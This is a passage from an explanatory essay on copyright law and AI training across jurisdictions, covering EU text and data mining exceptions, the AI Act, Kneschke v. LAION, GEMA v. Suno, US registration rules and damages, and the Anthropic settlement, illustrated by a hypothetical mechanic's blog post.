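Guadamuz also complained after the March 2026 hearing that Szpunar had used "training", "grounding" and "RAG" interchangeably (TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright* (2026)). The finished opinion separates training from grounding and RAG, and reaches nearly opposite conclusions about the two. The opinion does not bind the Court, though the judges often follow their Advocates General. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as still under deliberation.

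### Measuring the lost clicks

The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to share it. In March 2025 they made almost 69,000 Google searches, and about 18 percent of these produced an AI summary. Users clicked an ordinary search result on 8 percent of the visits with a summary and 15 percent of those without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1 percent of the visits with one. Google called the method flawed. One weakness of the comparison is that summaries appear more often for long, question-like searches, and people may click less after those anyway.

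Mehrzad Khosravi and Hema Yoganarasimhan (2026) found stronger evidence of cause and effect using Wikipedia, which covers the same subjects in many languages. They compared English articles, whose readers had begun to see Google's AI Overviews, with the matching articles in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, whose readers had not yet. Across roughly 161,000 pairs, AI Overviews reduced daily traffic to the English articles by about 15 percent. The loss was largest for articles on culture and much smaller for those on science and technology. Wikipedia's readers are probably not typical, but the comparison rules out many other explanations for Pew's gap.

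*OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million-article copyright case* (Rijo, 2026) reports that one side in the OpenAI litigation counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs. The publishers countered that OpenAI crawls their sites 1,500 times for each reader it sends. Neither number measures lost clicks, because the count of verbatim copies leaves out close paraphrase and a crawl doesn't correspond to a reader who would otherwise have visited.

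Under the fourth fair use factor, the harm must also come from the use of protected expression, so a click lost to a bare fact probably doesn't count. Experts told Law360 that news organisations must show either that chatbots use their prose or that AI dilutes the market for human journalism (*News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts*). None of these studies separates clicks lost to copied wording from clicks lost to unprotected facts. A court would most want that breakdown, but it would be very difficult to produce.

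### Competition law

Competition law may cover the losses that copyright does not, because a company can abuse a dominant position without copying a sentence. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's use of publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. It is examining whether Google pays publishers fairly and whether they can refuse this use without losing their place in search. Britain's competition authority proposed in January 2026 to make Google let publishers opt out of AI Overviews. In the United States, Penske Media, which publishes Rolling Stone, and the education company Chegg each sued Google under antitrust law in 2025.

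Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, criticises Szpunar's claim that publishers would have a strong bargaining position because chatbots need news. He argues that a publisher who blocks Google's bots risks losing most of its readers, while Google can use another publisher's article. He counted 34 statements about the market in Szpunar's opinion, 18 of them unsourced. His objection seems right about Google, whose search engine and chatbot depend on the same bots, but weaker for Perplexity or Cohere, which a publisher can block without losing its place in Google's results.

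The mechanic is in a weaker position than any newspaper. The blog's robots.txt blocks Google-Extended, but that doesn't cover AI Overviews, which Google treats as part of search. When the Commission opened its case, a site could keep its text out of AI Overviews only by using controls that also removed its ordinary search snippets, or by leaving the search results altogether.

### Two answers about the hub

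Suppose a search product fetches the hub post and gives the cyclist seven numbered steps in new words, the torque figure and a link to the blog. That answer is lawful with or without the link. The company still made at least one temporary copy of all 600 words, and it has to rely on fair use unless that copy disappeared too quickly to count as one. The defence looks good, because the post is practical, the copy stayed hidden and the answer was lawful. In Europe, the mechanic would have to rely on ordinary copyright. Szpunar's test would not help, because the press publishers' right covers journalistic publications, not a tradesperson's blog.

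Now suppose the product prints the post almost word for word, including the detail about the tablecloth, with the same link underneath. The cyclist then has no reason to click. Cote and the Second Circuit condemned this kind of substitute, and the link helps the company no more than it helped Meltwater. The company could not easily blame the cyclist, since its own system chose the page. The mechanic would also have better evidence than almost anyone complaining about training, because the answer links to its source and shows the copied words.

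## The law outside the United States

Fair use is an open-ended test, so American judges can excuse kinds of copying that legislators did not foresee. Most other countries have no such test, and their statutes instead list the uses that need no permission. Any other copying infringes. A company that trains a language model in one of these countries needs licences or an exception written for automated analysis. Where such exceptions exist, they differ in whether businesses may use them and whether authors can refuse.

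### Two exceptions in European Union law

The EU's 2019 copyright directive defines text and data mining as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. Articles 3 and 4 permit copying for that purpose:

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations, libraries, museums and archives | Anyone |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any, including commercial |
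| Access | The copier must have lawful access | The work must be lawfully accessible |
| Can the owner refuse? | No, and a contract term that forbids the copying has no effect | Yes, by reserving the right |
| Keeping the copies | Securely, for research and for checking its results | As long as the mining requires |

The directive requires member states to allow certain uses in their own statutes, so national courts apply national versions. In Germany these are sections 60d (research) and 44b (everyone) of the Copyright Act. Both exceptions let the miner copy a work, but not publish the copies. An archive that hands out the full text of web pages would need some other justification.

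An ordinary blog easily meets the access condition because, under the directive's preamble, it covers content that is freely available online. But according to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), Advocate General Szpunar said in his opinion in *Like Company v. Google* that developers who rely on Article 4 must avoid obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries. If the EU's top court agrees, Article 4 will not excuse a developer who downloads a pirated novel for training. Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed on this point under American law.

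Article 4 lets the owner refuse by making a reservation of rights, which must be express and made "in an appropriate manner". For text on the web, that means by machine-readable means. Most of the argument in Europe has been about the machine-readable requirement.

### Kneschke v. LAION

Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer, sued LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg that publishes free datasets for training image generators. The largest, LAION-5B, has 5.85 billion entries, each pairing a link to an online image with a description. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), which reproduces a press release from Germany's Federal Court of Justice, describes how LAION built it in the second half of 2021. LAION took links and descriptions from an American dataset, downloaded the images, and used software to check that each description matched its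 picture. It discarded the poor matches and kept only the links and descriptions of the rest, so the dataset contains no images.

One of the downloads was a watermarked preview of a photograph by Kneschke, which a stock agency had put on its website. In its terms, the agency told visitors not to "use automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to reach anything on the site.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024 (English machine translation in Pesch, 2025). It rejected LAION's argument that the download was only a temporary copy, because LAION had fetched the image deliberately and any deletion happened because LAION had programmed its software to do it. The court then found that the research exception applied, because compiling a dataset is a step towards later knowledge even if it yields none itself, and LAION made the dataset available for free. It made no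 difference that companies also used the dataset.

Critics of that reasoning object that it lets a business benefit from copying done by a non-profit. This objection is weaker against LAION than it seems, because the dataset holds only links. A company that trains on LAION-5B has to download the pictures itself and needs its own exception for those copies. The objection is stronger against text collections, which usually contain the text itself. The law firm CMS warns in *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* that a court might decide differently about a dataset that stores works permanently or serves a commercial purpose.

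Kneschke lost his appeal on December 10, 2025. According to the court's press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), both exceptions protected LAION. The lower court had not decided whether the general one applied. Checking a picture against its description already counted as mining, so the judges did not need to decide whether training a model does too.

The appeal court allowed a further appeal in the Laion case, and the Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for September 3, 2026. On September 9, Preiss (2026) reported in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that the court was poised to send questions to the EU's top court about text and data mining, machine-readable opt-outs and research. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives December 17, 2026 as the date of the decision. A referral would probably delay a final answer by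 more than a year.

### Whether a plain sentence is machine-readable

The agency had written its refusal in ordinary English. The Regional Court did not have to decide whether such a refusal is machine-readable, but said it may well be. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, developers are expected to find refusals with "state-of-the-art technologies", which in the court's view include programs that understand written language. The judges also thought it would be contradictory to let companies use the exception to build better and better programs of this kind without requiring them to use those programs to detect refusals.

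The court considered two objections. Some lawyers think the argument is circular, because a crawler that analyses a page to find out whether it may do so is already mining it. The court replied that copyright restricts copying, not analysis, and that a crawler could check a page while making only fleeting copies, which another exception allows. Other lawyers cite an EU directive on public-sector information, in which "machine-readable" means a format that software can process easily. The court doubted that the term must mean the same in both laws, because the copyright directive balances the interests of two private parties.

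The appeal court set a stricter test. According to CMS, software must be able to capture the words and interpret them as an instruction not to mine the content. A program could have captured the agency's refusal, which appeared in the site's terms of use and source code. But Kneschke had not shown that a program could have understood it in the second half of 2021. The judges noted that generative systems capable of this came out only at the end of 2022.

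heise online's *AI Training* reports in its headline that a refusal written in plain language was not sufficient for the appeal court. That is true of a copy made in 2021, but the same wording would probably be sufficient against a copy made today, because both courts tied the answer to the technology available at the time of copying. The rule is awkward for developers, who must keep track of when they copied each page, but it fits the condition's purpose of letting crawlers notice refusals automatically.

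The 2024 judgment did not decide whether developers must follow machine-readable refusals such as robots.txt, although Utsunomiya and colleagues describe it as a ruling that they must do so strictly. The case concerned a reservation written as a sentence in a website's terms, and the court did not rule on it.

Other parts of the two judgments are useful to people who publish on somebody else's site:

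- **Who can refuse.** Both courts thought Kneschke could rely on the agency's reservation, since he sold his pictures through the agency on its terms.
- **How precise a refusal must be.** The lower court accepted a notice that covered everything on the site and did not mention German law. The appeal court accepted that a general ban on automated access included mining.
- **Who proves what.** The copier has to prove that there was no valid reservation. But the owner must first explain what the reservation was and, where necessary, why a machine could read it.

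A robots.txt file is machine-readable, but it may not exclude every crawler its owner means to exclude. In October 2024 an Amsterdam court heard a claim by Dutch news publishers against HowardsHome, a news-monitoring service. The publishers' robots.txt files excluded several AI crawlers by name but did not name HowardsHome, and the court did not accept them as a refusal addressed to HowardsHome.

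### Whether the exception reaches training itself

The Hamburg cases concerned only copying to build a dataset, not the later copying during training. According to an editor's headnote in Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Bavarian state's database of judgments, the Munich court held in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that section 44b covers copying to assemble training material but not copying during training, because the latter does more than prepare for mining. Szpunar, by contrast, thinks Article 4 usually covers training.

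Kneschke had also argued more broadly that the exception does not cover training generative models, an argument German scholars also support. They say mining is supposed to extract information hidden in the data, whereas a generative model exploits the creative content and competes with its authors. They add that legislators did not have such models in mind in 2019. The Regional Court was unsure how to separate the hidden information from the creative content of a digitised work. It also refused to judge a dataset by what a future model might produce, because almost any mining could contribute to a competing product and the exception would then permit almost nothing.

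The AI Act gives Szpunar's view its best support. It requires the makers of general-purpose models to respect reservations under Article 4, which would be strange if Article 4 did not apply to their work. The Munich judges' distinction is still compatible with the Act, because a reservation would matter when the developer builds the dataset. But their distinction would make the exception nearly useless to developers, who could lawfully collect a text for training but could not lawfully train on it.

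### What the AI Act adds

Article 53 of the AI Act places two copyright duties on anyone who puts a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, on the EU market. The provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for finding and obeying reservations of rights. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training. Makers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's other documentation requirements, but not from these duties.

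The European Commission's July 2025 template for the training-data summary covers the main public datasets, the kinds of licensed data, and the websites the provider scraped. Providers have to name only the largest tenth of the scraped domains, measured by the amount of content taken, and smaller companies may name fewer. A blog with a few dozen posts will almost certainly be missing from the list even if the provider scraped it.

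A voluntary code of practice, which came out the same month, spells out what a good copyright policy contains. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to:

- bypass no paywalls or other effective barriers, and leave out sites that courts or authorities have identified as persistent infringers;
- obey robots.txt and other widely used machine-readable refusals;
- take steps to stop their models from producing infringing output;
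- name a contact to whom copyright owners can complain.

The code also encourages, but does not require, companies that run search engines to avoid penalizing sites in search for refusing AI training. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show in some other way that they do.

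The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, with two more years for models already on the market. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the preamble, however, the Commission's AI Office should not check training data work by work. An individual author can send a complaint, but the Act provides no damages, so anyone who wants money for a particular text has to sue under national copyright law.

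### The United Kingdom

Britain left the EU before it had to put the directive into its own law, so Article 4 never applied there. Its own exception, section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, dates from 2014 and is much narrower. Someone with lawful access to a work may copy it for computational analysis if the sole purpose is non-commercial research. A contract cannot override this permission. But a researcher who passes the copy on without the owner's consent, or uses it for another purpose, infringes copyright. A British university therefore could not rely on section 29A to collect blog posts and give them to a company without the owners' consent.

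British law has no other exception that obviously fits commercial training. Unlike American fair use, fair dealing covers only listed purposes, such as criticism, quotation, news reporting and non-commercial research.

British governments have twice proposed a broader copyright exception for text and data mining. In 2022 ministers proposed allowing mining for any purpose, with no right for copyright owners to opt out, but dropped the plan after musicians and publishers protested. In December 2024 a new government consulted on an exception closer to the EU's Article 4, with an opt-out for owners and rules on transparency. Creative workers objected that they would have to police their own work across the web. According to the government's summary a year later, 3 percent of those who responded through the online form supported the plan, while 88 percent wanted developers to need a licence in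 every case. Because people chose whether to respond, these figures measure the strength of the opposition better than they measure public opinion.

The House of Lords tried several times to add transparency duties to the bill that became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but eventually settled for a requirement that ministers report on the subject by March 2026. By then the government had given up the opt-out as its preferred option. Section 29A remains in force, and developers are protected in Britain mainly because they usually train their models elsewhere.

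### Japan and Singapore

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act is among the most permissive rules anywhere. Yamada (2026), in *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI*, identifies three conditions: the user must not aim to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in the work, must stay within the scope necessary for the purpose, and must not unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner. The statute lists data analysis as an example of a use without enjoyment. The rule applies equally to companies and universities, and authors have no right to opt out.

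Enjoyment here means reading a story or listening to a song as its audience would. A program that counts how often one word follows another does neither, so ordinary training easily meets the test. Yamada calls this "appropriation without consumption" and objects that it inverts copyright, since the law permits the use precisely because nobody reads the work. The description is accurate, but whether it is a reason to reject the rule depends on the purpose of copyright. If copyright exists to let authors charge their audience, a use with no audience takes nothing from them. Yamada, however, is concerned with translators, who lose work to systems trained on their translations.

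The exception's other two elements limit its scope. In 2024 guidance, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs said that a developer loses the exception if it trains a model further on certain works so that the model will output their creative expression, because enjoyment is then one of the developer's purposes. Some commentators disagree, and Yamada cites a reading under which even that training involves no enjoyment and the law should deal with the copied output instead.

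The standard example of unreasonable prejudice is copying, without paying, a database that its owner sells for data analysis, which deprives the owner of a sale. The agency did not consider an author's bare objection to AI training enough. It gave more weight to a robots.txt block where there are signs that the site's owner plans to sell the content as a dataset. A refusal therefore matters in Japan only as evidence of a market, whereas in the EU it is enough by itself. The guidance does not bind judges, and the limit is largely untested in court.

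Singapore has both an American-style fair use defence and a specific exception for "computational data analysis" in sections 243 and 244 of its Copyright Act 2021. Such analysis includes using a work as an example to improve a computer program, and the Act gives the example of using images to train a program to recognise images. Commercial developers may rely on the exception, and copyright owners cannot opt out. Contract terms that exclude it are void.

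Under Singapore's Copyright Act, a person who copies works for analysis must have lawful access to them, must not use the copies for anything else, and may share the copies only to verify results or for joint research. Someone who gets round a paywall does not have lawful access, and neither does someone who breaches a database's terms of use, unless the breached terms are void. A website in Singapore can therefore restrict access or charge for it, but cannot open its pages to everyone and forbid analysis. A developer must also not copy from a source that it knows, or in flagrant cases should know, is pirated.

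### India and China

India has no exception for data mining. Section 52 of its Copyright Act allows fair dealing for private use and research, criticism, and reporting current events. It is unclear whether any of these covers a company training a commercial model. The news agency ANI put that question to the Delhi High Court in a 2024 suit against OpenAI.

In December 2025 a working paper from a committee of the Indian government's industry department proposed giving developers an automatic licence to train on any work they had lawfully accessed. Authors could not refuse, but developers would pay royalties to a single collecting organisation, which would pass the money on. A government-appointed body would set the royalties as a share of revenue. Nasscom, the technology industry's association, dissented and asked for a copyright exception that authors could opt out of.

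India's proposal suits writers who care more about payment than control. It avoids the separate negotiations that make licensing a single blog post uneconomic, but a pool of money divided among every author on the web would give most of them very little. Writers outside a collecting society would also have to register to receive anything. Until Parliament enacts the scheme, developers have only the uncertain protection of section 52.

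Chinese law is unclear on whether developers may train commercial models on unlicensed web text. Article 24 of the Copyright Law lists permitted uses, including private study and the copying of small amounts for teaching or scientific research. None clearly fits commercial training on whole works, and only other laws and regulations can add to the list. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to use training data from lawful sources and not to infringe intellectual property rights, but do not specify whether training on an unlicensed web page infringes those rights. The measures apply only to systems offered to the public in mainland China.

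Chinese courts have dealt mostly with AI output. In 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI service liable for generating pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese television hero, but refused to order it to delete training data because another company had trained the model. In another Ultraman case, a Hangzhou court also found the platform at fault over the images, but suggested that training could be lawful if it neither aimed to reproduce the original expression nor unreasonably harmed the copyright owner. Neither ruling binds other Chinese courts.

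| Place | Rule on commercial training | Opt-out | Unsettled point |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Article 4 permits copying lawfully accessible works for mining | Yes, machine-readable for online text | Whether training is mining, and which refusals count |
| United Kingdom | No exception; section 29A covers only non-commercial research | None needed | What will replace the abandoned reform |
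| Japan | Article 30-4 permits use without enjoyment | No | When training unreasonably prejudices the owner |
| Singapore | Section 244 permits computational data analysis | No, and contrary contract terms are void | How courts will apply the access condition |
| India | No specific exception | None needed now; none under the proposal | Whether compulsory licensing becomes law |
| China | No specific exception; training data must come from lawful sources | No statutory scheme | Whether unlicensed training infringes |

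### The hub post in Frankfurt, London and Osaka

Suppose three companies copy the whole hub post in December 2026 to train commercial models, one on servers in Frankfurt, one in London and one in Osaka. The mechanic lives in Ohio, but the Berne Convention requires Germany, the UK and Japan to protect the post as they would a local author's. The tablecloth anecdote should meet the EU's originality standard, since the EU's top court held in 2009 that copyright can protect even an 11-word extract if it expresses the author's own creation.

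In Frankfurt, the result depends on the mechanic's robots.txt file and on which company's crawler copied the post. The file disallows GPTBot in a form that the crawler can read, so OpenAI's copying would probably infringe. The file doesn't list ClaudeBot, so Anthropic could argue, on the Amsterdam court's reasoning, that nobody had refused it permission. If the blog also says "Do not use this site to train AI", that sentence might count as a refusal to Anthropic too, because software can now understand it. A German university could copy the post for research whatever the blog says.

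If the forum has reserved its rights, the mechanic can probably rely on that reservation for the three paragraphs pasted there, as Kneschke could rely on the agency's. If it hasn't, a reservation on the blog may not cover the copy on the forum. The directive does not specify whether a reservation applies to the text or to the place where the text appears.

In London the mechanic has the strongest case of the three, even without having refused anything. Section 29A does not apply because the company is commercial, so copying all 600 words without a licence is infringement.

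The company in Osaka can lawfully copy the post despite robots.txt and the sentence on the blog. The mechanic would have a stronger argument if the blog also sold its archive as a dataset for AI developers, because the copying would then compete with that product.

### Posted in Ohio, copied in Osaka, served in Munich

Copyright is territorial, so each country's law governs acts within that country, wherever the author posted the text. Article 5 of the Berne Convention gives authors the protection of the country "where protection is claimed", and EU rules on cross-border disputes follow the same principle. Copying the same text can therefore be lawful in one country and unlawful in another, and a single model may fall under several countries' laws.

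If the Osaka company offers its model to users in Munich, Japanese law governs the copying for training and German law governs what happens in Germany. The company could infringe there if it stored weights containing the mechanic's wording on a German server, or if its chatbot repeated the tablecloth story in that wording to a German user. But a general model has probably memorised nothing from the post. The only complete copy would then be the lawful one in Osaka, and the mechanic would have no claim over the training in either country. A system that retrieves the page live onto a German server, however, makes a new copy there.

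Developers have a reason to train where the law is most generous, and the EU's AI Act tries to remove it. Under its preamble, a provider that sells a model in the EU should have a policy that respects rights reservations made under EU law, wherever the training took place, so that companies cannot gain an advantage from lower standards abroad. The rule can fairly be defended as a condition of selling in Europe, like a safety standard for imported toys. But it cannot turn a lawful copy in Japan into an infringement, and a preamble helps interpret a law but does not itself create duties. It is an open question how far the Commission can punish a provider for ignoring a reservation when training in Japan.

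A German court has gone further by ruling on copying in the United States. In *GEMA v. Suno*, Suno had trained its music generator in the United States on recordings it took from YouTube by bypassing a system that hides each file's address. The Munich Regional Court (LG München I, 2026) ordered Suno to stop copying six works or parts of works for training in the United States, and to stop storing them inside a model in Germany. Each breach can cost Suno up to €250,000. The court also declared Suno liable for damages over four of the works, for both the copying in the United States and its actions in Germany.

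Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) calls the Munich court's decision against Suno the first European ruling that training wholly outside the EU can lead to copyright liability in Germany. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty* (2026) reports that the court applied American rather than German copyright law to the copying in the United States. It decided that fair use did not protect a generator whose outputs reproduce the works it learned from. SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) also reports a finding of no fair use under United States law. The German court thus ruled on whether fair use covers training, which American judges still dispute, in a case where the output contained recognisable copies, unlike in *Bartz*.

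The ruling offers individual writers less than it offers GEMA. The court could hear the American part of the case because a German statute lets collecting societies bring connected claims in one place. It added that GEMA is based in Germany and mostly represents German authors. An individual American writer has neither advantage. It is also unclear whether an American court would enforce an order about copying in the United States. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) points out that the judgment is not final.

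Anyone who sues over training must also show where it happened. Even Getty could not do this, with far more money for lawyers than a blogger has. A developer that keeps the same dataset in several countries needs a defence for each copy of the hub post under the law of the country where the server is.

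## Who can sue, and for how much

If a company copied the hub post on an American server and fair use did not excuse it, the mechanic would have a valid claim, but the claim might be worth less than the roughly $400 federal court filing fee. The most valuable remedies under American law depend on registration, and few people register blog posts.

Section 501 in the U.S. Code's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies* (2010) allows only the legal or beneficial owner of an exclusive right to sue for infringement. The mechanic is the legal owner. A beneficial owner is usually an author who has transferred the rights to a publisher in return for royalties. The cycling forum has only a non-exclusive licence, so it cannot sue over the three pasted paragraphs.

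### Registering before a lawsuit

Section 411, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 4*, bars a suit over a "United States work" until the owner has registered it. The hub post is almost certainly a United States work, since the mechanic wrote and published it in Ohio. To register a work, the owner sends the Office an application, a copy of the work and a fee.

Courts used to disagree about whether copyright owners could sue as soon as they had applied to register a work. Fourth Estate, a news organisation, had licensed articles to the website Wall-Street.com, which kept them online after cancelling the licence. Fourth Estate applied to register the articles and sued before the Copyright Office had decided. In *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019), the Supreme Court unanimously held that an owner must wait until the office has acted on the application. The owner can then sue over both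 earlier and later copying. If the office refuses registration, the applicant can still sue after notifying the office.

If a work is registered within five years after publication, the certificate counts as proof that the copyright is valid unless the other side shows otherwise. For later registrations, the judge decides how much weight the certificate deserves.

### Registering before the copying

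The timing matters most for money. An owner who wins can always claim actual damages, meaning the loss the infringement caused, plus any profits the infringer made from it. The alternative is statutory damages, which the court sets without proof of loss. Section 504, as published on the legal information site Justia, sets the range at $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the owner proves that the infringement was wilful. The legal scholars Samuelson and Wheatland object that the statute gives little guidance on where in that range an award should fall.

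Under Section 412, an owner can recover statutory damages and legal fees only if they registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of first publication. Suppose the mechanic publishes the post on March 1 and a crawler copies it on March 10. Registering in May would keep both remedies available against the crawler's operator, while registering in July would keep them available only for infringements that start after registration.

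A later copy may not count as a new infringement. The Ninth Circuit held in 2008 that a series of similar infringements by one party begins with the first. A company that copied a blog in 2023 and again for a new model in 2027 could therefore argue that a 2026 registration came too late for both copies.

A court can reduce the award to $200 if the infringer had no reason to suspect that the copying was unlawful. An infringer who had access to a copy with a proper copyright notice generally cannot use this defense.

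### What the hub post is worth

If the mechanic did not register the post in time, the most likely measure of loss is the licence fee the company should have paid, about $19 at the HarperCollins rate. A share of the company's profits would add little. If a model trained on 15 trillion tokens made a $10 billion profit, and a court divided that profit equally among the tokens, the post's 800 tokens would account for about 53 cents.

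The Copyright Office created a cheaper way to register web writing in 2020. One application covers between 2 and 50 "short online literary works", including blog entries, forum posts and social media posts. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Help* page sets these conditions:

- Each work has 50 to 17,500 words and first appeared online.
- The same author, or the same joint authors, wrote all of them, and not as an employee's work for hire.
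- The author published all of them within three consecutive calendar months.
- The claim covers only the text, so photographs need a separate application.

Purdue Global Law School listed the fee in 2024 as $65 for a group and $45 for a single work. At that price, a full group costs $1.30 per post. IPWatchdog (2020) explains that the owner may still seek a separate award for each work in the group. (If the mechanic had published the posts only as a collection, a defendant could argue that they were a compilation, which earns one award.)

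The table assumes that one company copied everything and lost on fair use:

| | Post not registered in time | Post registered in time | Group of 50 posts registered in time, all copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration fee | None, or $45 to sue | $45 | $65 |
| Lowest ordinary award | Provable loss, perhaps $19 | $750 | $37,500 |
| Highest ordinary award | Provable loss and profits | $30,000 | $1.5 million |
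| Highest award if wilful | The same | $150,000 | $7.5 million |
| Mechanic's legal fees | The mechanic pays | The court may make the company pay | The court may make the company pay |

The top row of awards is the realistic one for planning. A developer with a reasonable belief in fair use has a good defence against a claim of wilfulness, and most awards are far below the maximum. Each award covers one work, however many times the company copied it, so the three paragraphs on the forum don't add a second award. A mechanic who loses may have to pay the company's legal fees.

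Few bloggers write 50 posts in three months. Someone who posts weekly could file every quarter and register 52 posts a year for $260, or $5 each. Old posts are harder to register because each application can cover only one three-month period. Registering them now also would not make statutory damages available for copying that has already begun.

Two other routes avoid some of these rules. The Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal inside the Copyright Office, can award up to $7,500 for a work registered late, though the owner must have applied for registration before filing a claim. The company can opt out, and a large AI company probably would. A section 1202 claim, over a deleted byline for example, doesn't require registration and allows damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation.

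### The Anthropic settlement

The largest copyright recovery so far went almost entirely to people who had met these deadlines. After Judge Alsup's split ruling, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to the copyright owners of books in its pirated library. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, approved the deal on July 20, 2026 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*).

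To qualify, a book had to meet four conditions, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement* sets out:

1. Anthropic had downloaded it from one of two pirate libraries, Library Genesis or Pirate Library Mirror.
2. It had an ISBN, the standard book number, or an ASIN, Amazon's equivalent.
3. Its owner had registered it within five years of publication.
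4. Its owner had registered it before Anthropic's download, or within three months of publication.

The lawyers removed duplicates from Anthropic's roughly seven million files, applied the conditions, and listed the 482,460 works that remained. The Association of American Publishers noted that any book published or registered after July 2022, the month of the last download, was certainly excluded.

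The payment is about $3,000 per book, four times the statutory minimum. Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026), filed in September, gave the final number of claimed works as 449,731. After legal fees and other costs, that leaves about $3,060 per work before interest. The first instalment was to be about $2,200, expected to go out in the week of November 23 according to the official site, Anthropic Copyright Settlement. The remainder depends on Anthropic's last payment, due by September 2027.

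If a publishing contract is still in force, the author and publisher split the payment equally by default. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calculated that Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the list, stood to receive about $21 million. It also quotes an author who got nothing for three books that the publisher had neglected to register, while the publisher was taking half the money for two it had registered.

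Many people objected to the registration rule. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) observed that the most substantial objections came from people outside the settlement, whom the court declined to hear. Martínez-Olguín overruled the objections, reasoning that registration let every owner rely on the same kind of evidence and seek statutory damages. The third and fourth conditions closely track the statute, which requires registration within five years of publication for the evidence, and before the copying or within three months of publication for the damages. Without these conditions, the lawyers would have had to prove ownership and loss book by book, and the class might have collapsed.

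The hub post would have failed every condition because it was on a blog rather than in a pirate library, had no book number, and was not registered. Registering it would not have been enough. If the mechanic had collected the posts into an e-book, sold it on Amazon and registered it in 2020, and a pirate library had copied it, the whole book would have qualified for one payment of about $3,000.

The settlement did not release claims over unlisted works, so their owners kept them. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) emphasises that those who were paid also kept any claims over Claude's output and over Anthropic's conduct from August 25, 2025 onwards. But a preserved claim over an unregistered book is still for actual damages, not statutory damages.

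A settlement can include unregistered works but pay less for them. Freelance writers once sued publishers and database companies for putting their articles online without permission. Their first proposed settlement offered as much as $1,500 for an article registered in time and as little as $5 for an unregistered one. In 2011 an appeals court rejected it because nobody had separately represented the lowest-paid writers. If AI companies ever settle with people who write on the web, most of those writers will be in the lowest-paid group because their work is unregistered.

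### Proving that a company copied the post

In *Bartz*, Anthropic handed over every file it had downloaded from the two libraries, and the authors' lawyers compared the files with Copyright Office records and databases of book numbers. The mechanic's hub post has no such number, and copies of it may be missing the title and author. The mechanic normally can't demand a company's files before suing, and so needs some evidence from the start.

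The best evidence is probably the blog's server log, which records each visit. An entry showing that GPTBot fetched the hub post is good evidence that OpenAI copied it, particularly if the IP address matches those OpenAI publishes for its crawler, since anyone can imitate a crawler's name. But web hosts often delete logs after a few weeks. Common Crawl also has a public index searchable by web address. Finding the post there proves that Common Crawl copied it, but a developer that used the archive may have filtered the post out.

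Public disclosures are too general to show whether a particular post was copied. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but not a list of pages. The summary required by European law will seldom name a small blog either. Testing whether a model reproduces the post's wording works only if the model memorized it, which is unlikely. A mechanic with no log may never be able to prove that the post was copied, even if it was.

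### The three-year limit

Under section 507, an owner must sue within three years after the claim "accrued". Most appeals courts count the three years from when the owner discovered, or should have discovered, the infringement. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule is correct, but in *Warner Chappell v. Nealy* (2024) it held that an owner whose claim is timely under the rule can recover damages no matter when the copying happened.

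If a crawler copied the hub post in 2019 and the mechanic found out in 2026, a company would argue that the publicity about chatbots should have made any blogger suspect it years earlier. OpenAI made a similar argument against the newspapers suing it, but in April 2025 Judge Stein declined to dismiss their older claims at that early stage. The argument may get stronger every year, because by 2029 it will be hard for a blogger to claim never to have heard of AI training.

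The time limit for suing runs separately for each new infringement. If someone copies the mechanic's post into a new dataset in 2026, the mechanic has until at least 2029 to sue over that copy. Continued use of an existing model may not involve any new copying of the post, in which case it would not start a new period.

### What a takedown notice can reach

Section 512 gives copyright owners a remedy that is free and does not require registration. It protects online services from liability for their users' infringements if they meet certain conditions, which for hosts and search engines include removing material promptly when an owner complains. The owner's notice must identify the work and the infringing copy, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The Ninth Circuit requires owners to consider fair use before sending a notice.

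| Target | Effect of a section 512 notice |
|---|---|
| A stranger's copy of the hub post | The host will usually remove it. |
| A search result that links to the copy | The search engine will usually remove the link. The page stays online. |
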